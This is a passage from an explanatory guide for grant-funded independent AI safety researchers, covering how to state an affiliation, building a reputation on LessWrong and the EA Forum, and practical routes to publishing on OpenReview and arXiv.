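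An author can avoid most confusion about affiliation by writing "Independent researcher" under the title and adding a note at the end. In the note, the author can name the charity that employed them and administered the grant, and explain that it did not review the work. If the sponsor did review it, for instance because it was worried about a lawsuit, the author should say so. The sponsorship agreement may include requirements for using the sponsor's name, so the author should agree on the wording with the sponsor before submitting.

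### A reputation without an institution

AI safety has an unusual alternative to institutional backing in LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which publish research by people with no affiliation, some of them under pseudonyms. LessWrong's moderators screen newcomers' first posts based on the writing and don't ask for an employer. Readers, including people who decide on grants, then argue with the author in the comments, often within hours.

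John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes both became well known by posting their work on forums while living on grants. Their success doesn't show how often this works, because nobody has counted the people who posted good work that went unread. Popularity on a forum is also only a rough guide to quality, since a clear post on a fashionable subject will attract more readers than a tedious replication. Still, a stranger can judge Byrnes's reasoning from years of posts and replies, which are better evidence than a university affiliation.

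This reputation carries less weight with outsiders. An official considering a new rule, or a hospital deciding whether to share records, probably hasn't read the forum and doesn't have time to. They are likely to look at the institution first, and a researcher who needs to persuade them may do better with a university co-author than with any affiliation money can buy. AI has also made it harder to impress strangers through writing. Data & Society observes that a polished paper no longer indicates how much effort went into it, so a hurried reader may rely on the institution's name even more than before. Readers with more time can also check published code and data.

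For a researcher with one paper and two months of the grant left, spending $100 on a virtual institute would provide little of use beyond an email address. Posting a draft on a forum and registering with OpenReview while the comments come in would be more productive. Any commenter who has published several papers on arXiv will already have read the draft and may be able to endorse the author there.
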